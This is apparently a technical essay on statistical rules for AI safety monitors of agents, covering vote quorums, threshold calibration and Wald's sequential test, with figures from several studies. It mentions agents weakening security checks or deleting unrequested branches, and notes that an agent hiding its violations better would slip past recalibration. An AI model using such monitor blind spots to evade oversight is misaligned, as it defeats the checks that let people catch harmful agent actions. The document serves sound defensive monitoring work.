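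*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the strictest version of this approach. Juries of one to six open models read database queries written by AI and accepted a query only if every member approved it, so one flag was enough to reject it. Ullah and Serwadda tested every possible jury from six models on 492 queries, whose correctness they had established by running them on ten databases. They preferred unanimity to a majority for three reasons. A wrong query that is accepted can corrupt later decisions without anyone noticing, while a correct query that is rejected only goes to a human. Judges may also share a bias that a majority would amplify, and the unanimity rule is simple to audit.

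Some single judges let through more than 60% of the wrong queries. The best pairs and trios did slightly better, letting through somewhat less than 60% while still approving nearly all the correct ones. Juries of four and five let few wrong queries through but rejected many more correct ones. This pattern fits the quorum table, since each added judge is another chance of a flag. It doesn't show that unanimity is the right rule, because Ullah and Serwadda tested no other rule and did not quantify the cost of either error. Their main score, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, weights the two error rates equally and stayed fairly flat as juries grew. The argument about shared bias is also weaker than it looks, because if every judge approves the same wrong query, unanimity lets it through just as a majority would.

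The voters in all three studies were different models, and in the medical ones they were mostly different people. When a single monitor is called repeatedly, requiring more flags can still only lower each of the detection and false positive rates or leave it unchanged, because any item with four flags also has three. These experiments can't show how far each rate would fall.

### Disputed costs and unknown base rates

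The usual objection to this approach is that nobody knows how the cost of a missed problem compares with the cost of a false alarm. People can put a price on the five minutes a reviewer spends on a false alarm, but they disagree about how much harm an AI agent does by quietly weakening a security check, and reviewers, developers and the public each bear a different part of that harm. Requiring a majority of the verdicts to be flags appears to avoid this disagreement.

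Any required number of flags implies a range for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An operator who goes by the majority of five calls to the 70% monitor, when one item in 1,000 is a violation, is treating a miss as between 26 and 550 times as bad as a false alarm. Stating the range lets others object to it. Medicine has long used this kind of reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives the probability of disease at which a doctor should test or treat from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. For a monitor, the corresponding probability is 1/(1 + R), where a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm. If R is 100, an alarm is justified once the chance of a violation passes 1%. An item with exactly three flags out of five has about a 4% chance of being a violation, so an alarm is justified even though it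 will usually be false.

The operator does not need a precise estimate of the cost ratio. Each additional flag in place of a pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 21, so each required number of flags is best over a 21-fold range of cost ratios. Two people who estimate the ratio at 50 and 400 should both require three flags, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Where costs differ widely between kinds of action, an operator can set a separate requirement for each, such as one flag for deleting data and four for a harmless change of format.

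A team can choose the quorum based on how many alarms its reviewers can handle, instead of estimating the costs of errors. If they can handle 10,000 alarms per million items, the lowest workable quorum in the example is three, which produces about 9,400 alarms, compared with about 82,000 for two. Choosing three still implies a cost ratio below 550, but a manager may find it easier to agree on the number of reviewers than on the cost of a disaster.

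The unknown base rate is the more serious difficulty. With a cost ratio of 100, the best quorum for the 70% monitor is two if one item in 100 is violating, three if it is one in 1,000 and four if it is one in 10,000. Few operators could say which rate applies to their agents, and the monitor's own flags give little help. It flags 10.6% of all items when the base rate is 1% and 10.06% when it is 0.1%, so a small error in the measured false positive rate would hide a tenfold difference in violations. *Beyond Consensus* used this relationship between flag rate and base rate, with human labels to correct for the judges' leniency, to estimate what share of a model's output was valid. Its largest error was 1.2 percentage points, which is good when about 7.5% of the outputs are invalid but far too large to tell one violation in 1,000 from one in 10,000. An operator who doesn't know the base rate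 can at least work out the quorum for several plausible rates and see whether it changes.

The monitor's error rates can also change after the operator has measured them. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of valid references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name, prompt, temperature and random seed. If the 70% monitor's false positive rate rose from 10% to 20% and its detection rate stayed the same, an operator with a cost ratio of 100 would need four flags out of five instead of three. The operator therefore needs to check the quorum regularly against fresh labelled items.

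The most damaging assumption may be that every benign item has the same flag rate. Suppose again that a tenth of the benign items have a flag rate of 82% and the rest 2%, which keeps the average at 10%. Requiring all five calls to flag then produces about 37,000 false alarms in the stream of a million items, compared with ten in the quorum table. An operator still has to weigh misses against false alarms, but the formula fails because it uses only the two average rates. A safer procedure is to run all five calls on labelled items, count the errors at each possible quorum, and apply the cost ratio to those counts.

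## The case for keeping a score and calibrating its threshold

Counting errors on labelled items works for any number that rises with suspicion, not only the number of flags. An operator can average the monitor's outputs into one score and turn it into a decision only at the end. The score may be the vote share, the mean of several severity ratings, or the probability that the monitor assigned to the word "yes". The operator then sets the alarm threshold based on how high benign items score.

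Under a majority rule, three flags out of five produce the same alarm as five out of five. A score keeps that difference, so reviewers can start with the most suspicious item, and the operator can move the threshold later without running the monitor again.

### Limiting false positives

This approach usually replaces the cost ratio with a limit on the false positive rate. The operator sets the limit, say 1%, and looks for the rule with the highest detection rate that stays within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who published the theory behind it in 1933. It requires neither a base rate nor an estimate of how much harm a miss does, the two inputs that operators find hardest to supply when they use costs to set a quorum. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) recommends it where people cannot agree on the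 costs or find it morally unacceptable to weigh them.

The best rule under such a limit flags the items with the highest likelihood ratios. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (2026) states the full rule, which includes a weighted coin toss for items exactly at the threshold. The coin toss matters when a score can take only a few values. With five independent calls to the 70% monitor, requiring three flags gives 0.86% false positives and requiring two gives 8.1%. To use the whole of a 5% limit, the operator would raise an alarm on every item with three or more flags and on a random 57% of the items with exactly two. Detection would rise from 84% to 91%, but few operators would want to defend an accusation that depended on chance. A finer score makes the coin toss mostly unnecessary, because fewer items share the same value.

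### The mean and the most probable score

When a monitor rates severity from 1 to 9 in a single token, it computes a probability for each rating. The usual practice is to keep only the most probable rating, the mode. Suppose that on one item the monitor gives 40% to a rating of 2, 35% to 7 and 25% to 8, while on another it gives 60% to 2 and 40% to 1. The mode is 2 for both items, but the mean is 5.25 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

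*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether this difference carries information. Four models judged pairs of chatbot responses for which people had already picked the better one, and a tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows results for two of the models on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs, when each model rated the responses separately.

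| Judge | Accuracy of the mode | Accuracy of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating at once | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating at once | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 69.6% | 72.7% |

Ties explain nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode. When GPT-4o rated at once, the mode gave both responses the same rating in 17% of pairs, and the mean chose the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as 50%, so the mean gained 22 points on these pairs. That adds 3.7 points overall, out of a full difference of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points. On a finer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most probable ratings still tied in 20% of pairs.

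Reasoning before the verdict narrows the difference between the mean and the mode because it narrows the distribution of ratings. Once the written reasoning has reached a conclusion, the rating mostly repeats it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it reasoned first. But Wang and colleagues generated only one piece of reasoning per judgment, choosing the most probable token at each step. If tokens were sampled randomly instead, another call might produce different reasoning and a different rating, and averaging over many calls should restore some of the spread. They note that they did not try this.

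For a monitor that answers yes or no in one token, the mean is the probability of "yes", which is also the item's flag rate at temperature 1. If that probability is 73%, you can read it from one call, whereas the vote share of ten calls would estimate it with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Repeated calls are therefore useful mainly when the monitor reasons before answering or when the provider hides the probabilities, as some providers of leading models do.

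*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of averaging on records of agents working at a computer terminal. Its score is the mean rating, averaged again over repeated calls and several criteria. Accuracy was how often the score ranked a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task. Ordinary whole-number scores tied on 27% of pairs. Using the probabilities of 20 rating tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and going from one call to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging over three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with at most 76.4% for any one of them. A finer score therefore helped slightly more than 15 extra calls did, with almost no added computation.

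Ranking two attempts at one task is easier than monitoring, however. A task that makes every attempt look suspicious raises both scores and leaves their order unchanged, but it can push a benign item over a fixed threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested single items against fixed thresholds. Reasoning generally improved accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5. But with false positives limited to 1%, a small classifier that labelled prompts and responses as safe or unsafe detected 40.0% of unsafe items when it answered at once and only 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning had pushed most of its probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. A threshold high enough to exclude such an item would also exclude most of the unsafe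 ones.

The same study found that asking a model to state its confidence in words worked much worse than reading the token probability. On several datasets, stated confidence detected nothing at the 1% false-positive limit. Averaging the scores from a call with reasoning and a call without it recovered most of the advantages of each. For an operator with a strict limit on false positives, averaging these two scores is a better-supported use of a second call than repeating the first.

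### Setting the threshold step by step

A threshold set so that 5% of a sample of benign items score above it can still have a true false positive rate over 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%. This happens because a sample is as likely to contain slightly too few high scores as slightly too many, and too few makes the threshold too low.

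Their remedy leaves a safety margin. It works with any score, including a vote share, however the scores are distributed. The operator chooses the limit α and a tolerance δ, the accepted risk that the true rate exceeds α, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Collect n benign items that played no part in writing the prompt or training the monitor. This is the calibration set.
2. Score each one exactly as in deployment, with the same number of calls.
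3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Find the smallest rank k for which the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) is at most δ.
5. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm only on items that score above it.

The sum in step 4 is the binomial probability that at least k of the n calibration scores lie below t, where t is the score that exactly a share α of all benign items exceed. Each calibration score lies below t with probability 1 − α, independently of the others. The chosen threshold breaks the limit only if it lies below t, which requires at least k of the calibration scores to lie below t.

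With 1,000 benign items, a 1% limit and a 5% tolerance, k is 996, so four calibration items may score above the threshold, compared with ten under a simple 1% cut. The true false positive rate will then average about 0.5%, half the limit, and the stricter threshold will reduce detection somewhat. With 10,000 items, about 83 may exceed the threshold, and the average rate rises to about 0.84%.

A minimum number of items follows from the same reasoning. The highest threshold the procedure can set is the top score in the calibration set, and even that one is too low if all n scores happen to lie below t. This happens with probability (1 − α)^n, which must be no greater than δ, so

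n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

| Limit on false positives | Benign items needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are bare minimums. An operator with exactly 299 items must set the threshold at the highest score any of them received, so one benign item with an unusually high score can make the threshold useless.

Benign items are plentiful, but someone has to confirm that they are benign. If one item in 1,000 is a violation, a random sample of 2,995 will contain about three violations, probably with high scores. Leaving them in the calibration set raises the threshold, which keeps false positives within the limit but misses more violations. Reviewers can prevent most of this by reading only the few dozen highest-scoring items, since a violation with a low score hardly affects the threshold.

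A vote share also has only n + 1 possible values when there are n votes, and many benign items may share the highest one. In the earlier example, where a tenth of benign items have a flag rate of 82%, about 3.7% of all benign items receive five flags out of five, so the only threshold on five votes that meets a 1% limit is one that flags nothing. Requiring 20 flags out of 20 calls could meet the limit, but a violating item with a flag rate of 70% would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection.

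### A test on mathematical proofs

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) contains the most thorough test of thresholds on vote shares. Nie, Ye and colleagues used language models to screen AI-written mathematical proofs before experts read them. They call a correct proof "valid" and treat it as the positive class, so their labels are the reverse of those used in monitoring. A correct proof corresponds to a benign item, a faulty proof to a violating item, and a rejection to a flag. In monitoring terms, their "false negative rate" is the false positive rate, and their "true negative rate" is the detection rate. The stakes also differ, because correct proofs are rare in their application and rejecting one may throw away a discovery.

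The three test sets contain between 94 and 200 proofs each. Putnam100 comes from a university competition, Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions with expert labels, and FirstProof-Eval covers research problems. The researchers chose two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, to imitate problems beyond a monitor's ability. They collected 64 verdicts on each proof, then drew 16 of them at random 2,000 times and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of faulty proofs detected with false positives limited to 0%, 5% and 10%, in that order. A rule that broke the limit counts as flagging nothing.

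| Test set and model | One call | Any of 16 flags | All 16 flags | Best threshold on vote share | Checking proposed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, gpt-oss-120b | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 20 | 0 / 38 / 46 | 0 / 70 / 78 |
| Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b | 0 / 54 / 54 | 0 / 2 / 46 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 61 / 69 / 76 | 83 / 85 / 85 |
| FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b | 0 / 0 / 43 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 27 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 36 / 49 | 50 / 58 / 61 |
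| Putnam100, gpt-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 63 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 26 / 35 / 35 | 29 / 58 / 75 | 72 / 83 / 87 |
| Hard2Verify, gpt-5-mini | 66 / 66 / 66 | 83 / 83 / 83 | 51 / 51 / 51 | 83 / 83 / 83 | 86 / 86 / 86 |
| FirstProof-Eval, gpt-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 43 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 19 / 32 / 32 | 19 / 43 / 49 | 34 / 60 / 65 |

Acting on any flag and waiting for all 16 are the lowest and highest thresholds on the same vote share. Nie and colleagues picked the best threshold on the proofs they were testing, so it could not do worse than either fixed rule, but the sizes of the differences are still informative. For gpt-5-mini on Putnam100, the best threshold detected 58% at the 5% limit, while requiring all 16 flags detected 35% with the same calls. The best threshold also differed between test sets, which could only be known from labelled items. For gpt-5-mini, acting on a single flag was as good as any threshold on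 Hard2Verify, but it exceeded even the 10% limit on the other two sets.

The 0% column deserves little weight because the test sets contain only 35 to 50 correct proofs. A rule that flags none of 35 could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 8%.

In a further experiment, the researchers set the threshold in advance, as an operator would have to. They scored 100 correct proofs from other Putnam problems with gpt-oss-120b and applied the order-statistic procedure with a 10% tolerance. For the 5% limit, the procedure set the threshold at the 99th lowest score, which was 16 out of 16 because at least two of the correct proofs had received all 16 flags. No proof could exceed that threshold, so voting detected nothing. For the 10% limit, voting detected 17 of 58 faulty proofs (29%) and flagged one of 50 correct ones. The best thresholds chosen with hindsight had detected 38% at the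 5% limit and 46% at the 10% limit, so much of the benefit in the table disappears when the threshold is set in advance.

In most cases, adding votes stopped improving detection within a few dozen calls. Between 16 and 64 calls at the 5% limit, gpt-oss-120b's detection rate fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. More calls give a more precise estimate of each proof's flag rate but don't change the rate itself.

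Changing the question put to the model helped far more. The researchers' own method, OSVerify, first has a model divide the proof into parts and list possible errors in each. Then 16 separate calls examine each possible error and decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error received. At the 5% limit, this method raised gpt-oss-120b's detection on Putnam100 from 38% to 70%. With a threshold set in advance, it detected 45 of the 58 faulty proofs, where voting had detected none, and wrongly flagged two of the 50 correct ones.

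OSVerify makes many more calls than voting, but the extra computation does not explain the gain. With about 128,000 tokens per proof and the same limit, voting detected 41% on Putnam100 and OSVerify detected 86%. Adding votes also kept improving detection when the votes concerned specific errors. On FirstProof-Eval with no false positives allowed, going from 10 to 30 votes per error raised gpt-5-mini's detection from 14% to 52%, though that figure is unstable because there were only 35 correct proofs.

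A monitor could work the same way. One call might suggest that an agent deleted remote branches the user had not mentioned, and further calls would check only that claim against the record. Nobody has shown that the gain would be as large. A proof contains everything needed to find its errors, while the record of an agent's work may omit what the user authorised.

### When agreement is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) gives strong evidence that a vote share of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of guilt. It analyses 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course, who put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. On four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, in 62% of cases,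 but was wrong in only 36% of them. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who asked.

The data have weaknesses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis, notes that the answers to each question come from different people using different prompts, and that nobody recorded the model version. Ding repeated part of the study with one prompt and a known version, on 48 questions with 20 calls each. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the smaller model, though the two were equally accurate. Shuffling the answer options changed many majority answers, so some of the agreement came from the order of the options. A monitor that chooses between flag and pass may be less affected by order. The questions were also very hard, and a monitor judging easier items would presumably be right more often when its verdicts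 were consistent.

An operator can calibrate a threshold without treating the vote share as a probability. If many benign items receive nine flags out of ten, the calibration set will contain such items and the threshold will rise above nine. The false positive limit still holds, but the monitor detects less, as when calibrated voting on Putnam100 flagged nothing. An operator who wants a probability still has to combine the error rates with the base rate, even when the votes are unanimous.

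### Scarce violations

The procedure needs no labelled violations, which is a practical advantage. But without them, an operator cannot tell what share of violations the threshold catches, or whether a different prompt or score would catch more. If 20 labelled violations are available and 14 score above the threshold, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. Narrowing the margin to five points would take more than 300 labelled violations.

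More verdicts from the monitor cannot make up for missing human labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a judge to test whether a model fails too often. If the judge has detection rate d and false positive rate f, and a share r of the outputs are failures, it flags a share f + (d − f) × r of the outputs. They estimate d and f from a small set of human labels and make the test stricter to allow for the error in those estimates. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the test remained clearly weaker than one that used the true rates. Extra judge labels would not have made it as strong, because the error in the estimates of d and f depends only on the number of human labels.

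Some operators would rather limit misses than false alarms. The same procedure can do this if the classes are swapped, but it then needs violations for calibration. A 5% limit requires 59 examples of the protected class. A lung cancer dataset described by Tong, Xia and colleagues has only 31, and Anthropic's test of auto mode had only 52 real violations. Operators with too few examples can assume that scores follow a known distribution, such as the normal curve, and estimate its tail from the examples they have. This is risky for monitors because their scores tend to bunch at the extremes. Operators can also plant artificial violations, though these may be easier or harder for a monitor to detect than real ones.

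### When the monitored system changes

The binomial bound assumes that future benign items resemble those in the calibration set. A new version of the agent, a new group of users or a new tool can break that assumption, and the false positive rate can then change substantially even if the threshold stays the same. At a threshold of one half, the reasoning classifier of Chegini and colleagues flagged 6.7% of safe items in one dataset and 44.1% in another. Even among datasets consisting only of model responses, the rate ranged from 9.3% to 44.1%.

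Setting a separate threshold for each kind of item is a partial solution. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) does this for a program that detects AI-written text. The scores of human writing varied substantially between categories, so users say which of eight categories a text belongs to, and the program applies that category's threshold. This requires more labelling, since each category needs its own calibration set. With a 0.1% limit, ten kinds of agent task would require nearly 30,000 benign items.

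The operator can also recalibrate regularly on recent items and watch the alarm rate in between. When violations are rare, almost all alarms are false, so the share of items that raise an alarm is a good estimate of the false positive rate. If the threshold was set for 1% and alarms climb to 3%, either violations have risen from one in 1,000 items to at least 20 in 1,000, or benign items have begun to score higher. Reviewing a few dozen alarms will usually show which. Frequent recalibration has a small drawback, because each new threshold carries a fresh 5% risk of exceeding the limit. An operator who recalibrates 20 times should expect to exceed it about once.

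Neither precaution would reveal that an agent had become better at hiding its violations. The scores of those violations would drop below the threshold while benign scores stayed the same, so the alarm rate would hardly change. Detecting the drop would require newly labelled violations.

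## The case for sampling until the evidence suffices

The rules so far fix the number of calls before the first verdict arrives, so an obvious item gets as many calls as a doubtful one. An item with four passes in a row gets a fifth call, just as an item with two flags and two passes does. An operator could instead look at the verdicts as they arrive and stop once there are enough to decide.

The simplest way to stop early changes no decisions. If an alarm requires four flags out of nine calls, the operator can stop at the fourth flag or the sixth pass, because the remaining calls cannot change the outcome. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives a stopping condition of this kind for votes among any number of answers, and it needs no labelled items. For the monitor that flags 70% of violating items and 10% of benign ones, stopping at the fourth flag or sixth pass cuts the average from nine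 calls to 5.7 on violating items and 6.6 on benign ones, though stopping before the outcome is certain saves more calls.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The operator chooses a tolerated false positive rate α and a tolerated miss rate β, then proceeds as follows.

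1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Call the monitor and add the logarithm of the verdict's likelihood ratio to the total. With detection rate d and false positive rate f, this is ln(d/f) for a flag and ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)), a negative number, for a pass.
3. If the total is at or above ln((1 − β)/α), raise an alarm.
4. If the total is at or below ln(β/(1 − α)), clear the item.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

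For the 70% monitor, a flag adds 1.95 to the total and a pass subtracts 1.10. With α at 1% and β at 5%, the upper limit is 4.55 and the lower limit is −2.99. Three straight flags bring the total to 5.84, which raises an alarm, and three straight passes bring it to −3.30, which clears the item. Two flags and a pass leave the total at 2.79, between the limits, so the operator calls the monitor again, and a third flag then raises the alarm.

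The limits hold because every sequence of verdicts that ends in an alarm is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable for a violating item as for a benign one. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences shows that the detection rate is at least (1 − β)/α times the false positive rate. Since the detection rate cannot exceed 100%, the false positive rate is at most α/(1 − β), or 1.05% here. The same argument for cleared items shows that the miss rate is at most 5.05%.

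Wald also found a quick way to estimate the average number of calls: divide the average final total by the average change per call. On a violating item, each call adds 1.03 on average. The total ends near 4.55 in 95% of cases and near −2.99 in the rest, an average of 4.18, so the test takes about four calls. On a benign item it takes about 3.7. These estimates are slightly low because they assume that the total stops exactly at a limit, but three flags overshoot the upper limit by more than a point. Counting every possible sequence gives 5.0 calls on violating items and 4.2 on benign ones. The overshoot also makes errors rarer than the operator asked for.

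| Rule | Violating items flagged | Benign items flagged | Average calls, violating | Average calls, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 0.86% | 5 | 5 |
| Four flags out of nine | 97.5% | 0.83% | 9 | 9 |
| Wald's test | 96.6% | 0.48% | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The smallest fixed test that meets both error limits makes nine calls per item and requires at least four of them to flag it. In the stream of a million items with 1,000 violations, Wald's test catches 966 violations, raises about 4,800 false alarms and uses 4.2 million calls, while a majority vote of five uses five million calls.

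Sampling until the evidence suffices helps even more with a cautious monitor. If the monitor flags 30% of violating items and 2% of benign ones, a flag adds 2.71 to the score and a pass subtracts only 0.34. Two flags in the first four calls raise an alarm, while clearing an item without any flags takes nine passes. By Wald's approximation, meeting the same limits of 5% and 1% takes an average of about seven calls on a violating item and eleven on a benign one. A majority vote over nine calls catches only 10% of violations. These figures again assume that every violation is equally likely to draw a flag.

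### The optimality result and its conditions

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average. This holds for violating items and benign items separately, so an operator cannot lower the average for one by accepting a higher average for the other. The result requires that the observations be independent and that there be just two possibilities, each with known probabilities. For a monitor, this means that every violating item has a flag rate of exactly 70% and every benign item has a flag rate of exactly 10%.

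Real items have flag rates in between. At a flag rate of 36%, flags and passes cancel out on average. Such an item takes nearly nine calls on average and sets off an alarm about 40% of the time. An operator will therefore want to cap the number of calls and, at the cap, decide using the cost ratio and base rate, as with the quorum. In the example, a cap of nine calls would cut sampling short for about 3% of benign items and 6% of violating ones.

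The test also depends on the error rates the operator enters. If the monitor's false positive rate rose from 10% to 20% without anyone noticing, Wald's test would flag about 5% of benign items instead of 0.5%. The fixed test, which requires four flags out of nine calls, would flag 8.6%, so this weakness is no reason to prefer a fixed number of calls. Neither test corrects stable errors, which recur when the monitor judges the same item again.

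Making calls one at a time is slow. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay by calculating the smallest number of further calls that could be enough for a decision, typically two or three, and sending them all at once. For the 70% monitor, the first batch would be three calls, which are enough to decide 73% of benign items and 37% of violating ones.

### Checking after every call

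Repeating an ordinary significance test after every call, and stopping once it gives a positive result, produces too many false alarms. Suppose that after each call the operator calculates the probability that a benign item would draw at least as many flags, and raises an alarm if that probability is below 5%. This rule raises a false alarm on 4.3% of benign items if it is applied only once, after 20 calls, but on 9% if it is applied after each of the 20, because every check is another chance for a false alarm. With no limit on the number of calls, every benign item would eventually set off an alarm. Lee and colleagues make this objection to Adaptive-Consistency, an earlier method for deciding when to stop sampling a model's answers.

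Statisticians avoid the problem with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that resembles a gambler's stake. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the item is violating. With the 70% monitor, each flag multiplies the stake by seven and each pass divides it by three. On a benign item the bet is fair, because 10% × 7 + 90% × 1/3 = 1, so the average stake stays at 1 however long the game lasts. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. For example, a gambler who quits on reaching 100 still ends with 1 on average, so the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%.

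The stake in this example equals the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, and the alarm level of 100 is close to Wald's 95. But the operator may now stop for any reason, such as a tight budget or a busy server, and the false positive limit still holds. It also holds if the assumed detection rate is wrong. If the monitor flags only 50% of violating items, the bet is still fair on benign items, and the stake grows more slowly on violating ones. In return, the operator gives up the limit on misses, which depends on knowing how violating items behave.

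### Stopping rules for language models

Most current work applies these ideas to exam questions, where a model answers the same question many times and its most frequent answer is taken as final. Lee and colleagues use Wald's test to decide whether the leading answer is more probable than the runner-up. They compared this method with taking the majority of 40 samples on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and GSM) and one set of science questions (GPQA Diamond).

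| Questions and model | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, Wald's test | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini, low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

The ten-point gain in the first row is only three problems out of 30. In the other rows, the test lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points and saved about 85%. Adaptive-Consistency saved between 48% and 83% on the same tasks at similar accuracy, so the proper correction for repeated checking did not reduce the savings here.

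Much of the saving comes from a setting that would suit a monitor badly. Lee and colleagues set β very high, close to 1 − α, which puts the lower limit near zero. The test then stops almost as soon as the evidence is mixed and returns whichever answer is ahead. They found that a model with no dominant answer is usually wrong anyway, so there is little point in sampling further. With a monitor, the same setting would result in the fewest calls on disputed items, where a further verdict is most likely to change the decision.

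Another rule is to stop when one answer leads by k votes. It is the symmetric case of Wald's test. If a monitor is right equally often on violating and benign items, a flag and a pass carry equal weight, so the running total depends only on the number of flags minus the number of passes. When each call is right with probability p, the correct side wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. They used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for each move and took the first answer to lead by three votes. The system made every move correctly. The formula explains why a small lead was enough.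 If one call in 1,000 gave a wrong answer, a lead of two would leave about one error in a million moves, while a lead of three would leave about a 1 in 1,000 chance of any error in the whole puzzle.

The formula assumes that errors are independent from call to call. In two runs over 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten when an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens. They therefore discarded long answers and answers in the wrong format instead of repairing them, which reduced repeated errors. An operator could likewise discard a rambling or malformed verdict and call the monitor again.

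A fixed lead is a poor substitute for Wald's test when the monitor's error rates are unequal. With the 70% monitor, a lead of three catches 92.7% of violations and takes an average of 6.4 calls on each, while Wald's test catches 96.6% and takes 5.0. The lead rule does flag only 0.14% of benign items. With the cautious monitor, which flags violating items on 30% of calls, a lead of three catches only 7% of violations. It fails there for the same reason as the majority does, because it tends to select the verdict the monitor gives more often.

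### The most frequent answer and the right one

Meyerson and colleagues explicitly state the condition that no wrong answer may be more likely than the correct one. Methods with formal guarantees have the same limitation. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) certify that a chosen answer is the model's most frequent one, a guarantee they call "distinct from answer correctness". Their method uses an e-process that multiplies the stake by 1 + λ for each vote for the chosen answer and by 1 − λ for each vote for its closest rival, where λ is the size of the bet. Because a language model can produce unanticipated answers, the method also requires proof that the chosen answer is more probable than any answer not yet seen. The operator can stop sampling at any time, and the chance of a false certificate still stays below the chosen level.

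Applied to a monitor, such a certificate would establish that the item's flag rate is above one half. At the 1% level, this takes at least seven calls, because six straight flags would occur 1.6% of the time even if the flag rate were exactly one half. Wald's test reaches a decision after three flags because it tests whether the item is violating, and a benign item with a 10% flag rate draws three straight flags only once in 1,000. The number of samples that Ota and colleagues need grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers, so confirming the majority at a flag rate of 55% takes roughly four times as many calls as at 60%. The certificate also would not show that the item is violating, since a benign item that the monitor flags 82% of the time would quickly receive one for "flag" as its most frequent verdict.

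Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, add a third outcome. Their rule estimates the gap between the top two answers, then stops early, uses the remaining samples for a vote, or refuses to answer because the sampling budget is too small to separate them. On grade-school mathematics with a small open model, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question, but declined 18.8% of the questions. On harder problems, it refused half of the difficult ones and was right on 82.5% of the problems it answered. These results come from a version without a formal guarantee, because the version with one cannot reach a conclusion from so few samples. A monitor could pass refused items to a person. But Liu and colleagues warn that when the model's most probable answer is wrong, their rule accepts it with the same confidence as a right one.

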